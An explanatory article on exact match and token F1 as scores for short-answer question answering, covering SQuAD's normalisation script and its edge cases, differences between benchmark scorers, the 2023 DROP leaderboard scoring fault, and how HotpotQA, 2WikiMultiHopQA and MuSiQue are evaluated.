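# Exact match as a measure of question answering: how it works, where it fails and what can replace it

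## Short-answer questions and how they came to be marked by string comparison

Question answering is the part of natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) in which a system answers questions asked in ordinary words. Much of the research uses short factual questions, such as who invented the paper clip or how many calories a Big Mac has. A benchmark, a shared test on which researchers compare systems, stores one or more accepted answers, called reference answers, with each question. The string that a system returns is called its prediction. Exact match gives a prediction one point if, after some light clean-up, it is the same string as a reference answer, and no points otherwise.

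A developer wants to know whether the system's answers are right. A careful person could usually judge this, but people are slow and cost money, and the developer needs new judgments every time the system changes. A metric is a substitute for those judgments, and it is good to the extent that its marks agree with the ones careful people would give.

### What the system has to work with

In reading comprehension, the system receives a question and a passage that contains the answer. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which later benchmarks copied. It has over 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. One question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the reference answer is "gravity", from the words "falls under gravity" in the paragraph.

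In open-domain question answering, the system is given no passage, so it has to find the answer or already have it. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) kept SQuAD's questions and answers but withheld the paragraphs. Their system, DrQA, instead searched the whole of English Wikipedia, which then had about five million articles. A search component picked five articles per question, and a reading component looked for the answer in them. The reading component scored 69.5% by exact match when it was given the right paragraph and 49.4% when it was given only the right article. When DrQA had to search all of Wikipedia, the score was 27.1%.

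Search failures explain some of that drop, since the five articles contained the answer for only 77.8% of the questions. But Chen and colleagues attributed a large part of it to the questions, which people had written while looking at a specific paragraph. Without that paragraph, the wording can be ambiguous.

A system can also answer without looking anything up. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, trained T5, a Google language model, to produce answers from the question alone. They called this closed-book question answering because, as in a closed-book exam, T5 had to rely on what it had learned beforehand instead of searching a source such as Wikipedia. The largest T5 had 11 billion parameters, the numerical weights that a model adjusts during training. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, it did about as well as several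 systems that searched, but not as well as the best of them.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines search with a model that writes its own answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, attached a search component, the retriever, to a language model called BART. For a question *x*, the retriever assigns a probability to each passage *z*. BART reads the question and the passage together and assigns a probability to each possible answer *y*. One version of the system then adds up over the *k* most promising passages:

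$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

An answer can therefore be chosen because several passages each make it fairly likely, even if no single passage is conclusive. This system had only 626 million parameters, but it could search 21 million chunks of Wikipedia. It scored 44.5% by exact match on Natural Questions, against 34.5% for the closed-book T5, which had 11 billion parameters. The reason for using RAG has not changed much since. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) says that it helps with factual questions beyond a model's training data, but requires extra storage, and extra computation for each answer.

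A system of this kind can answer from what the model learned in training or from a passage supplied when it answers. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, call these parametric knowledge and contextual knowledge. Supplying a passage does not guarantee that the model uses it. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model answered 39.7% of SQuAD questions without seeing the paragraphs, while a counterpart trained on anonymised text answered 1.9%. *NanoKnow* (2026) compared small language models and found that the larger ones answered more questions from memory and gained relatively less from a passage. Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024), in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*, define a model's known knowledge as the questions it answers correctly without context.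 Memory and passage can also disagree. If the question is who the US president is, the model's training data may be out of date and the passage current. *DisentQA* (2022) describes a model that gives two separate answers, one from the passage and one from memory, whereas an ordinary system gives one string without indicating its source.

### Questions that need more than one passage

A multi-hop question is meant to require combining facts from two or more passages. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected about 113,000 such questions, with answers, in *HOTPOTQA*. Their opening example asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple".

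One of the two paragraphs is about Mother Love Bone, a Seattle rock band, and identifies its frontman as Andrew Wood, who died days before the scheduled release of the band's debut album, "Apple". The other is about "Return to Olympus", the only album by the band Malfunkshun, and identifies the lead singer as Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone. A reader gets from "Apple" to Wood in the first paragraph and from Wood to Malfunkshun in the second. Yang and colleagues call a link such as Wood a bridge entity. The dataset also lists the sentences a reader needs, called supporting facts, and this question has five.

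The reference answer is the single word "Malfunkshun". The question is supposed to test reasoning, but the score depends only on whether the system returned that word.

### Copying a span or writing freely

An extractive system answers a question by copying a continuous piece of a passage, which researchers call a span. DrQA's reading component gives every word in the passage one probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end. It then picks the start and end whose probabilities have the highest product, with the end at most fifteen words after the start.

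A generative system, such as T5 or BART, writes its answer one word or word-piece at a time and can use words that aren't in the passage. It can therefore use a passage that contains clues to the answer but not the answer itself, which an extractive system can't do. Lewis and colleagues' generative system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions cases in which none of the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. An extractive system would have scored zero on those cases.

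Spans are much easier to mark, though. A passage of *M* words has *M*(*M* + 1)/2 possible spans, so a 150-word paragraph has 11,325. The system and the person who wrote the reference answer both choose from this finite list. Since they copy from the same text, they will normally agree on the spelling of a name or the format of a date, but they can still disagree about where the answer begins and ends. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked SQuAD's question writers to highlight the smallest segment that answered the question, and collected at least two further answers to each test question from other people, so that a prediction had several chances to match.

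They said one attraction of the format was that spans are "easier to evaluate" than free-form text, but admitted that the format may rule out the more interpretative questions found in school exams.

Even under these conditions, people's answers did not always match. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one person's answers as predictions and scored them against the others'. The score was 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Most mismatches involved optional phrases. For example, one person highlighted "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough".

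Free-text answers don't come from a closed list. Someone who knows why precipitation falls might write "gravity", "the pull of the Earth" or a full sentence, and only the first is the same string as the reference answer. Datasets with free-form answers have therefore mostly used other scores. The survey *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) lists ROUGE-L and BLEU-1, which measure how much the wording of two texts overlaps, for MS MARCO, where human editors wrote the answers in their own words. Yang and colleagues thought these scores unreliable because they correlate poorly with human judgement. Benchmark designers around 2018 therefore had a fairly good reason to prefer short answers copied from a text, but that reason supports exact match only as long as systems keep to this format.

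### From human assessors to a script

Earlier large evaluations relied on people to mark answers. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology helped to found, added a question-answering track in 1999. For the first three years, a system could return up to five text snippets per question, each with the identifier of a supporting document, and human assessors judged them. Voorhees and Tice, in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (2000), found that assessors legitimately disagreed about whether a response answered the question, but that the systems' relative scores were stable despite this.

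After the conference, a developer who improved a system had new snippets but no assessors to judge them. This is a small problem in ordinary document search, because every document has an identifier and the developer can look up whether an assessor approved it. Answers are harder to check. According to *Question Answering Collections*, the TREC page that distributes the old test data, two systems very seldom return the same string, and it is very difficult to determine automatically whether the difference matters. TREC's remedy was a set of answer patterns, templates that a correct string should fit, which the page calls only a "partial solution". For example, patterns cannot detect when a correct answer comes with a document that doesn't support it, a case for which assessors had a separate verdict from the second year on.

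In 2002 TREC stopped accepting snippets and asked for exact answers. *Evaluating the Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2003) illustrates the reason with a question about which US river is called the Big Muddy. The year before the change, assessors had accepted "the Mississippi", but they had also accepted a jumble of fragments in which "Mississippi" appeared between "Mud Island" and "Memphis". Under the new rules, a response was marked right only if it consisted of exactly the answer and the accompanying document supported it, while inexact, unsupported and wrong responses received no credit.

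People still made the decision, and Voorhees tested their consistency by having three assessors judge every response. They disagreed on 1,886 of 15,948 responses, or about half of the 3,725 that remained after excluding those all three thought plainly wrong. Asked whom Tom Cruise was married to, for example, some assessors accepted "Kidman" as the answer, while others insisted on "Nicole Kidman". Voorhees concluded that exactness is "essentially a personal opinion".

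The ranking of the systems barely changed, however. Voorhees ranked them by number of right answers, first with the official verdicts and then with each single set of verdicts. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.945, where 1 means an identical order and 0 is what chance would produce. Voorhees argues that a method for comparing systems only needs to place better systems above worse ones reliably. A metric could do this while marking many individual answers incorrectly.

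TREC 2002 had 500 questions. SQuAD, released in 2016, had 107,785, because the neural networks of the time needed large training sets. Its development set, the portion for checking a system while building it, had 10,570 questions, too many for people to mark by hand each time someone adjusted a network. A script could compare the strings instead, and the span format made that comparison reasonable.

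Researchers then used SQuAD's scoring script beyond the dataset's original format. Chen and colleagues kept the script when they had a system answer SQuAD's questions from the whole of Wikipedia. They also reported exact match on three other collections, including TREC questions from 1999 to 2002, for which human assessors had originally judged the answers. Researchers turned Natural Questions into an open-domain test by keeping only the questions with answers of at most five tokens (words or word-pieces). Srivastava and Memon list ten short-answer datasets from 2013 to 2019, and for six of them the metrics are exact match and F1. HotpotQA adopted both metrics from SQuAD in 2018 and added others for supporting facts.

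By 2020 some systems wrote their own answers instead of extracting them from a text, but researchers still scored them by exact match. Roberts and colleagues pointed out that exact match assumes extraction, whereas T5 writes its answers freely. They found that it had marked correct predictions wrong for trivial reasons, such as the difference between "April 15" and "April 15th". Lewis and colleagues also reported exact match for their generative system, which let them compare it with earlier extractive systems. Some recent work has moved to other methods. *NanoKnow*, for instance, uses a language model to judge its answers. Language models can now answer in whole sentences, and one that replies to the HotpotQA question with "Andrew Wood's former band was Malfunkshun" is correct, but exact match gives the reply zero because the reference answer is a single word.

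## How exact match and token F1 are computed

SQuAD came with a 94-line Python scoring script that takes a file of predictions and a file of reference answers and prints two percentages, exact match and F1. Later benchmarks copied much of this code, so its quirks also affect scores on datasets that otherwise have little in common with SQuAD.

### From two strings to a score

Before comparing a prediction with a reference answer, the script puts both through the same clean-up, called normalisation. It has four steps, always in this order:

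1. Change every letter to lower case.
2. Delete all ASCII punctuation, meaning the 32 marks on a standard American keyboard. They include the hyphen, full stop, comma and apostrophe, and also symbols such as $ and %. The characters on either side close up.
3. Replace "a", "an" and "the" by a space wherever they stand as whole words.
4. Reduce each run of spaces to one space and trim the ends.

If the prediction is "The U.S. Supreme Court" and the reference answer is "US supreme court", lower-casing turns the prediction into "the u.s. supreme court", deleting punctuation gives "the us supreme court", and removing articles and extra whitespace leaves "us supreme court". The reference answer becomes the same string, so the prediction gets one point.

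If a question has several reference answers, the script compares the prediction with each and keeps the best result. It then averages over all questions. Writing *n* for normalisation, *p*ᵢ for the prediction on question *i* and *R*ᵢ for the reference answers to that question, the score over *N* questions is

$$\text{EM} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{r \in R_i}\ \mathbf{1}[\,n(p_i) = n(r)\,]$$

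where the bold **1** equals 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. One matching reference is enough, however many others disagree. A question for which the system returned nothing counts as zero.

The script removes punctuation before articles, so "10 a.m." becomes "10 am". In the reverse order, it would remove the "a" of "a.m." as an article and leave "10 m". Rajpurkar and colleagues wrote that their metrics ignore punctuation and articles, but did not mention that the code also ignores capitalization. Anyone who rebuilt exact match from that description alone would mark "Gravity" wrong when the reference answer is "gravity".

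### Hard cases

Normalisation is meant to remove only the differences between answers that don't matter, but running a few awkward answers through the code shows that it sometimes removes differences that matter and keeps ones that don't.

Deleting the full stop turns "3.5" into "35", so a system that is wrong by a factor of ten gets full marks. Likewise, "-5" matches "5", and "$5" matches "5%". Yet "3.5" does not match "3.50", because the script turns them into "35" and "350".

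The article rule removes the word "a" even when it is a letter used as a name. "Vitamin A" becomes "vitamin", which matches the bare word "vitamin". If the whole answer is "A", as it might be for a question about blood groups, the rule leaves an empty string. The original script then accepts any prediction that also becomes empty, such as "the" or a lone question mark.

Normalisation causes another problem in SQuAD 2.0, the 2018 version, which added over 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer. On those, a system should return an empty string. The SQuAD 2.0 script first discards any reference answer that normalises to nothing, and if none is left it treats the question as unanswerable. So a system that declines to answer gets full marks on a question whose only reference answer is "A", which normalises to nothing. *SAGE-QA* (2026), an evaluation on SQuAD 2.0, still uses this normalisation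 for exact match but does not count an answer that becomes empty as a refusal to answer.

Other pairs ought to match and don't:

- "s-block" becomes "sblock", while "s block" keeps its space.
- "two" and "2" stay different, since the script has no rule for numbers.
- "José" and "Jose" stay different, since it has no rule for accents. Computers can also store "é" either as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. The script does not reconcile these, so "José" can fail to match a "José" that looks identical on the screen.
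- "1914-1918" with a hyphen becomes "19141918". The en dash, the longer mark that printed books use in date ranges, is not an ASCII character, so "1914–1918" passes through unchanged.

Most of these failures were unlikely for extractive systems, which copy the accent or dash along with the answer, but a system that writes its own answer may not reproduce them. The false matches seem less worrying in practice, since they require a wrong prediction to differ from the reference only in characters that the script deletes. Still, dates and other numbers make up 19.8% of the answers in SQuAD's development set, and punctuation often affects what a number means.

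In all these examples, the same words are written differently. Normalisation does not recognise paraphrases or aliases, such as "JFK" for "John F. Kennedy".

### Token F1

The script's other score gives partial credit. It normalises both strings as before, splits them at the spaces into words (tokens) and counts how many words they share, ignoring order. Precision is the share of the prediction's words that also occur in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference answer's words that also occur in the prediction. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low. If the prediction has |*p*| words, the reference |*r*|, and they share *c*, then

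$$P = \frac{c}{|p|}, \qquad R = \frac{c}{|r|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{|p|+|r|}$$

*CollabFlow* (2026) gives the short form on the right. A repeated word counts as many times as it appears in both strings. As with exact match, the script takes the best score over the reference answers for each question, then averages over questions.

Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the system returns "movement of the monsoon trough". Normalisation removes "the", leaving four words in the system's answer and two in the reference, with two in common. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2, and F1 is 4/6, or 0.67, while exact match is 0.

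F1 also ignores word order. "79 AD" and "AD 79" fail exact match but share both words, so F1 is 1. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) tested changes in date order and spelling on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic. They took 12 answers that had received full marks from DROP's official scorer and rewrote each without changing its meaning. Six got a different regional spelling, such as "colour" for "color", and six got a different date order, such as "21 April 2025" for "April 21, 2025". The exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%, and F1 fell from 100% to 77.2%. The rewritten dates kept full F1, while the respelled answers lost 45.7 F1 points on average.

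Twelve pairs is a small sample, and since Nayeem and Rafiei wrote the variants themselves, the test does not show how often real systems produce them. It does show that F1 doesn't help when a word is written differently, because F1 only gives credit for whole words that match. "José" against "Jose" also scores zero by F1, as do "two" against "2" and "sblock" against "s block".

F1 gives credit to some answers that are plainly wrong. If the reference answer is "not guilty" and the system returns "guilty", the system's one word matches one of the two in the reference, so F1 is 2/3, or 0.67. "15 April 1913" matches two of the three words in "15 April 1912" and scores 0.67, the same as the harmless "movement of the monsoon trough". "Abel killed Cain" scores 1 against "Cain killed Abel" because F1 ignores word order.

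Long correct answers score lower than these. The sentence "Andrew Wood's former band was Malfunkshun" has six words after normalisation, and the reference answer has one, so F1 is 2/7, or 0.29. For a one-word reference answer, a correct prediction of *m* words scores 2/(*m* + 1), which drops below 0.1 at twenty words. A wordy model's score therefore depends heavily on how many extra words it writes around the answer.

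The average F1 is nearly always higher than exact match, because identical strings score 1 on both and partial matches get credit only from F1. The exception is again the answer "A", which normalization reduces to an empty string. The original script finds no words in common between two empty strings, so a system that correctly answers "A" gets 1 by exact match and 0 by F1.

### What people score

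Rajpurkar and colleagues reported human scores of 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1 on the test set, and 80.3% and 90.5% on the development set, a gap of about ten points in both cases. Mismatches usually involved an optional phrase, and exact match gives such answers no credit while F1 gives them a good part of it. Human F1 was higher for dates (93.9%) than for verb phrases (82.4%), where it is less obvious which words belong to the answer.

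A reader who understands the passage still loses 23 points under exact match, mostly on answers that aren't wrong. The comparison with machines is also slightly unfair to people, because the script checks a system's prediction against every stored answer but checks the human prediction against one fewer, since that prediction was itself one of the stored answers.

The reported human score also changed. *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset* (Rajpurkar, 2017) gave 82.3% exact match and 91.2% F1 on the same test set. The post describes essentially the same procedure and does not explain the five-point rise in exact match. Stanford University's SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard lists human scores of 86.8% exact match and 89.5% F1. These scores are less than three points apart, partly because unanswerable questions allow no partial credit, since any non-empty response is wrong.

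### Other scripts, other rules

TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, has a scoring script that looks almost the same as SQuAD's. The main difference is that it replaces punctuation with a space instead of deleting it. It also replaces curly quotation marks and apostrophes, which SQuAD's script leaves unchanged, and compares each prediction with a list of aliases for the correct answer. TensorFlow distributes a copy of the script.

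Replacing punctuation with a space correctly splits "s-block" into two words and keeps "3.5" distinct from "35". But it also turns "U.S." into "u s", which no longer matches "US", and "1,000" into "1 000", which no longer matches "1000". "10 a.m." becomes "10 m" because the script removes the standalone "a" as an article.

VQA, a benchmark of questions about images, has more elaborate rules. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, its code keeps decimal points, deletes commas between digits and converts number words to digits. It restores missing apostrophes in contractions, so that "dont" becomes "don't". It also keeps colons, because they often occur in times such as 2:50 pm, and replaces most other punctuation with a space.

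The table applies the three sets of rules to the same pairs.

| Pair | Same answer? | SQuAD | TriviaQA | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3.5" / "35" | no | match | no match | no match |
| "1,000" / "1000" | yes | match | no match | match |
| "U.S." / "US" | yes | match | no match | match |
| "s-block" / "s block" | yes | no match | match | match |
| "two" / "2" | yes | no match | no match | match |
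| "Vitamin A" / "vitamin" | no | match | match | match |
| "José" / "Jose" | yes | no match | no match | no match |

VQA's rules do best on these examples, but each rule handles only a particular kind of answer, and none handles the examples with vitamins or accents.

HotpotQA's script has the same normalisation as SQuAD's, but it compares each prediction with only one reference answer. It also sets F1 to zero if either the prediction or the reference answer is "yes" or "no" after normalisation and the other is different. This rule is probably meant to stop a prediction such as "yes and no" from scoring 0.5 on a yes/no question. But a system that replies "Yes, both are American" when the reference answer is "yes" also gets zero, where SQuAD's F1 would give it 0.4. Similarly, the prediction "No" gets zero instead of 0.67 when the reference answer is the film title "Dr. No". The script also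 scores the supporting facts and combines those scores with the answer scores.

The SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA scripts remove only English articles, so the French answer "la Seine" does not match "Seine", and the German "der Rhein" does not match "Rhein". They can also delete a foreign word that looks like an English article. The Spanish city of A Coruña is also known as La Coruña, but the scripts delete the Galician article "A" and keep the Spanish "La", so the two names do not match. Anyone who uses the scripts for another language has to replace this step, which strictly speaking makes the score a different metric.

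### One name, several measures

Papers often report "exact match" without saying which rules they used. Farea and Emmert-Streib (2024), in *Experimental Design of Extractive Question-Answering Systems*, measured how much this can matter. They trained DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, on SQuAD and scored it by three definitions, all of which they had found in papers or software under the name "exact match":

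- The normalised definition compares the text of the two answers after clean-up, as SQuAD's script does.
- The position definition ignores the text and requires the predicted span to start and end at the same tokens as the reference span.
- The averaged definition computes the share of correct starting positions and the share of correct end positions, and takes the mean of the two.

If the reference answer is "an algorithm" and the model picks "algorithm", the normalised definition gives 1. The position definition gives 0 because the span starts one word late. The averaged definition gives 0.5 because the end is right. It is hardly a measure of exact match, since a span can get half a point with the wrong start.

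In one typical run, the same trained model scored 0.609 by the normalised definition, 0.541 by the position definition and 0.673 by the averaged one. Over all the SQuAD 1.1 runs, the normalised score was on average 0.049 above the position score, and the averaged score was 0.061 above the normalised score. No fixed correction converts one score into another, because their order changes with answer length. The normalised definition gave the highest score for one-word answers, and the averaged definition did for five-word answers.

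For comparison, Farea and Emmert-Streib collected 40 published SQuAD results and calculated how far each paper's best method was ahead of the others. The mean lead was 0.054, about as much as changing the definition of exact match can shift a score. They concluded that some, or many, of the reported improvements may be due to the choice of exact-match score.

That conclusion goes further than their evidence. The similar sizes show that a mix-up could produce such an improvement, but Farea and Emmert-Streib did not identify a paper in which one had. A mix-up is unlikely on the official SQuAD leaderboard, because Stanford keeps the test set private and runs the submitted models itself. The risk is greater when authors copy a rival's score from another paper and compute their own with different code.

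Their paper also gets some of these details wrong. Its formula for the normalised definition compares the two answers as unordered collections of words, so "AD 79" would match "79 AD", which SQuAD's script does not allow. In one example they remove "in" as well as the articles, so that "2009" matches "in 2009". Their table of published results lists the SQuAD 2.0 figures for human performance, 86.8% by exact match and 89.5% by F1, as the figures for the original SQuAD.

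Definitions still varied in 2026. *FlowSteer* (2026) applies one set of rules to HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and keeps hyphens in compound words. Its F1 formula counts each distinct word once, so "New York, New York" scores 1 against "New York", whereas SQuAD's script gives 0.67. *XDomainBench* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, accepts a number close enough to the reference answer. Otherwise it cleans up answers very little, to avoid "hidden intelligence" in the scorer. It strips surrounding quotation marks and a leading "Answer:", but its listed edits do not include removing articles.

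Both choices are defensible, but the resulting scores can't be compared with those from the original scripts. *CollabFlow* calls for a record of any departure from a benchmark's own evaluator, especially in normalisation. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) uses official-style normalisation for each dataset and labels its results "EM-match" and "EM-nonmatch" instead of correct and wrong, because a long answer can contain the reference answer and still fail exact match.

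### When the script broke a leaderboard

In late 2023, a scoring script produced odd results in Hugging Face's public ranking of openly available language models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had recently added DROP to the ranking's tests. Better models should have scored higher on DROP, as they did on the other tests, but the overwhelming majority of models scored below 10 out of 100 by F1. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post traces the low scores to two faults.

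One fault was in the normalisation. DROP's scorer rewrites every number in the same format, so that "10" becomes "10.0". To find the numbers, it first splits the text at separators such as spaces and hyphens, but it did not count a line break as a separator. Many models gave the right answer, "10", then started a new line and wrote another passage in the style of the examples in their prompt. The scorer treated "10", the line breaks and the word "Passage" as one piece of text, which is not a number, so it left the "10" unchanged. A later step did split the text at the line breaks, but by then the reference answer was "10.0" and the prediction was "10". The two had no word in common, so the correct answer scored zero.

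In the discussion thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user had reported the same problem with the output of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The user suggested cutting off the output at the word "Passage:" before scoring it. On 30 November the maintainers replied that they had been investigating for weeks and that this was not the only problem.

The other fault was that the evaluation stopped each model at the first full stop. A model writing "12.25" was cut off at "12", and none of the five models that the investigators examined closely had a correct result on an answer with a decimal point. When an answer had no full stop, the model kept writing until it produced one. The better models imitated the prompt's format most closely, so they added the most surplus text and lost the most F1.

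Hugging Face cut the stored outputs at the first line break and rescored them. The DROP scores then agreed well with the models' results on other tests, which suggests that most of the strange pattern came from the scoring rather than the models. But rescoring could not recover the decimals that the full stop had cut off. A proper fix required rerunning more than half of the examples, and the last full update of the leaderboard had taken eight years of GPU time.

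The fault in the number rule came from DROP's own script. EleutherAI, a research group, had written the evaluation software to follow that script very strictly, so using the official code more carefully would not have helped. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone wrote a new version of its scoring.

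## Why HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue are scored this way

Exact match is most reliable when a question has one short answer that people normally write in one way. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, three widely used sets of multi-hop questions, were all built using methods that make such answers likely. All three also include scores for the evidence, because a score for the answer alone was not considered enough, but these scores are often missing from later results.

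### HotpotQA: questions about linked articles

Yang and colleagues started from the links between Wikipedia articles. If the first paragraph of one article links to a second article, the subject of the second can serve as a bridge entity. They showed paid online crowd workers the first paragraphs of two linked articles and asked them to write questions that required both. Each answer had to be yes, no or a span of whole words from the text.

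For comparison questions, the workers saw paragraphs about two similar things, such as two bands. Some of these are yes/no questions, because those are harder to answer from one article. A reader who has only the article on Iron Maiden can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", but needs both articles to tell whether the two bands come from the same country.

In a sample of 100 answers, 68 were names of people, places, organisations, artworks and the like, 9 were dates, 8 were numbers and 6 were yes or no. Only 9 were adjectives or common nouns, such as "conservative" or "comedy", for which a reader could easily choose another word.

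Exact match and F1, both taken from SQuAD, were a sensible choice for answers like these. However, HotpotQA has only one reference answer per question, so a system's answer is compared with only that one.

The choice of test questions may have made this worse. Yang and colleagues trained a model on the data, and it answered 60% of the multi-hop questions correctly with high confidence. They put those questions into the training set and drew the development and test sets from the rest. Any model has more trouble matching an oddly worded reference answer, so this procedure would tend to keep questions with such answers in the test sets. Yang and colleagues compared the kinds of reasoning in the two groups, but not the wording of the answers.

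### Supporting facts and joint scores

In HotpotQA, a system must also list the sentences that support its answer. The scoring script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, compares this list with the stored supporting facts. Precision and recall are calculated as in token F1, but over sentences instead of words. Supporting-fact exact match is 1 only if the two sets are identical.

The joint scores combine the answer (ans) with the supporting facts (sup), question by question:

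$$P^{\text{joint}} = P^{\text{ans}} P^{\text{sup}}, \qquad R^{\text{joint}} = R^{\text{ans}} R^{\text{sup}}, \qquad F_1^{\text{joint}} = \frac{2\,P^{\text{joint}} R^{\text{joint}}}{P^{\text{joint}} + R^{\text{joint}}}$$

Joint EM is 1 if both the answer and the set of supporting sentences match exactly, and 0 otherwise. A system that submits no supporting sentences for a question gets zero on both joint EM and joint F1 for that question.

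Suppose a system answers "Malfunkshun" to the question about Mother Love Bone and lists four of the five supporting facts, omitting the sentence that says Mother Love Bone was an American rock band formed in Seattle in 1987. The answer is an exact match, supporting-fact precision is 1 and recall is 4/5, so joint F1 is 0.89. Joint EM is 0 because one supporting fact is missing, although a reader arguably doesn't need that sentence.

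Yang and colleagues gave a simple baseline system the two necessary paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones. It scored 45.46% on answer EM but only 12.04% on joint EM, so about a quarter of its exactly matched answers came with exactly the right list of sentences. When it had to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles instead, its answer EM was 25.23% and its joint EM was 2.63%.

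The fall from 45.46% to 12.04% doesn't mean that the model guessed three quarters of its correct answers. Crowd workers scored only 52.30% by joint EM, against 82.55% by joint F1, so people often disagree about exactly which sentences are supporting facts. The model's list of supporting facts also doesn't record how it reached its answer, because one component of the network classifies each sentence as a supporting fact or not and another picks the answer. Either component can be right when the other is wrong.

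### 2WikiMultiHopQA: questions from a database

In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Duong Nguyen and colleagues (2020) wanted a fuller account of the steps between question and answer. They generated questions by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, a database whose entries correspond to Wikipedia articles. Wikidata stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object.

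A database can list several objects for the same subject and relation. If it lists three children for one person, for example, a question asking for the name of that person's child has no single answer. Ho and colleagues discarded ambiguous cases and required the answer to appear in the Wikipedia article. The resulting answers average 1.94 words, and 31.2% of them are yes or no.

Yes/no answers suit exact match because "yes" has few acceptable variants. They are also easy to guess. A system that guessed at random on every yes/no question and failed all the others would still score 15.6% on average.

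2WikiMultiHopQA supplies evidence triples with each question, and a system has to produce them along with the answer and the supporting facts. For the Mother Love Bone question, the triples might be (Mother Love Bone, member, Andrew Wood) and (Andrew Wood, former band, Malfunkshun). This is a stricter test than choosing sentences, because the system has to output the relation that connects each step to the next. The joint score is computed from the product of the three parts' precisions and the product of their recalls.

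According to Alab-NII's official page for *2WikiMultihopQA*, a baseline adapted from HotpotQA's scored 36.53% on answer EM, 1.07% on evidence EM and 0.35% on joint EM. Later systems scored far higher, but their ranking depends on which metric is used. A 2022 system based on the language model BigBird beats another system, CRERC, on answer EM (74.05% to 69.58%), but CRERC beats it on joint EM (49.80% to 39.30%).

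The baseline results on the same page suggest that 2WikiMultiHopQA's answers leave less room for partial credit than HotpotQA's. The baseline's answer F1 is 7.4 points above its answer EM, compared with 13.5 points for the similar baseline on HotpotQA.

### MuSiQue: questions built from other questions

MuSiQue, the latest of the three, originally used F1 rather than exact match, although many papers now report exact match for it.

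*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) builds multi-hop questions from single-hop ones. The single-hop questions came from five existing datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions, and two were joined if the answer to one was a named entity mentioned in the other. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and another question asks who succeeded Sam Nujoma. Together they become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The reference answer is the answer to the second question, Hifikepunye Pohamba. Crowd workers wrote the combined questions, which take two to four steps to answer.

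MuSiQue's answers are short because the source datasets had short answers. A combined question also inherits any peculiarity in the wording of the answer to its last single-hop question. To remove likely errors, Trivedi and colleagues ran five trained models on the single-hop questions and dropped those for which no model's prediction shared a word with the reference answer. This step removes some questions that models can't answer, whereas HotpotQA's designers had removed questions that were easy for a model. It should therefore leave fewer reference answers that nobody can match.

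Other filters in MuSiQue also use F1 as a rough sign of correctness, with thresholds chosen by reading predictions and judging at what F1 their meaning matched the reference answer. For instance, "President Barack Obama" has an F1 of 0.8 against "Barack Obama", but exact match would mark it wrong.

The MuSiQue paper reports answer F1 and support F1, which measures whether a system found the right paragraphs. The official script prints the same two scores, and the instructions reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *MuSiQue* show them as 0.423 and 0.676 for one of the original models. Because the script doesn't print exact match, later users who added it had to write their own rule for what counts as a match.

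A second version, MuSiQue-Full, includes each question twice, once with paragraphs that lack a necessary fact. A system has to judge whether each copy can be answered. If it misjudges either, it gets zero for the pair. Otherwise, it gets its F1 on the answerable copy. A system therefore can't do well by always producing a plausible short string. One model's answer score fell from 52.3 on the ordinary version to 34.8 on this one.

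### Which datasets accept another name

Short answers can still have several names, but HotpotQA has no aliases.

Ho and colleagues originally kept one name per entity in 2WikiMultiHopQA. In December 2020 they added Wikidata identifiers for answers, a file of aliases and a new version of the scoring script that reads the file. The identifiers cover every question that follows a chain of facts from one entity to another, but only those comparison questions that are about a country, a country of origin or a country of citizenship. The official page still gives commands for both versions of the script, so two people can follow its instructions and get different exact-match scores for the same predictions.

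MuSiQue's data has a field for answer aliases, as does *musique-2hop*, a copy of the two-hop questions on Hugging Face. The official evaluation instructions don't mention the field, so someone who writes their own exact-match code may compare predictions with only the main answer.

| Dataset | How the questions arose | Official answer scores | Official evidence scores | Aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
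| HotpotQA | Crowd workers wrote them about paired paragraphs | EM, F1 | Supporting facts, joint | None |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Templates filled from Wikidata | EM, F1 | Supporting facts, triples, joint | Separate file, since December 2020 |
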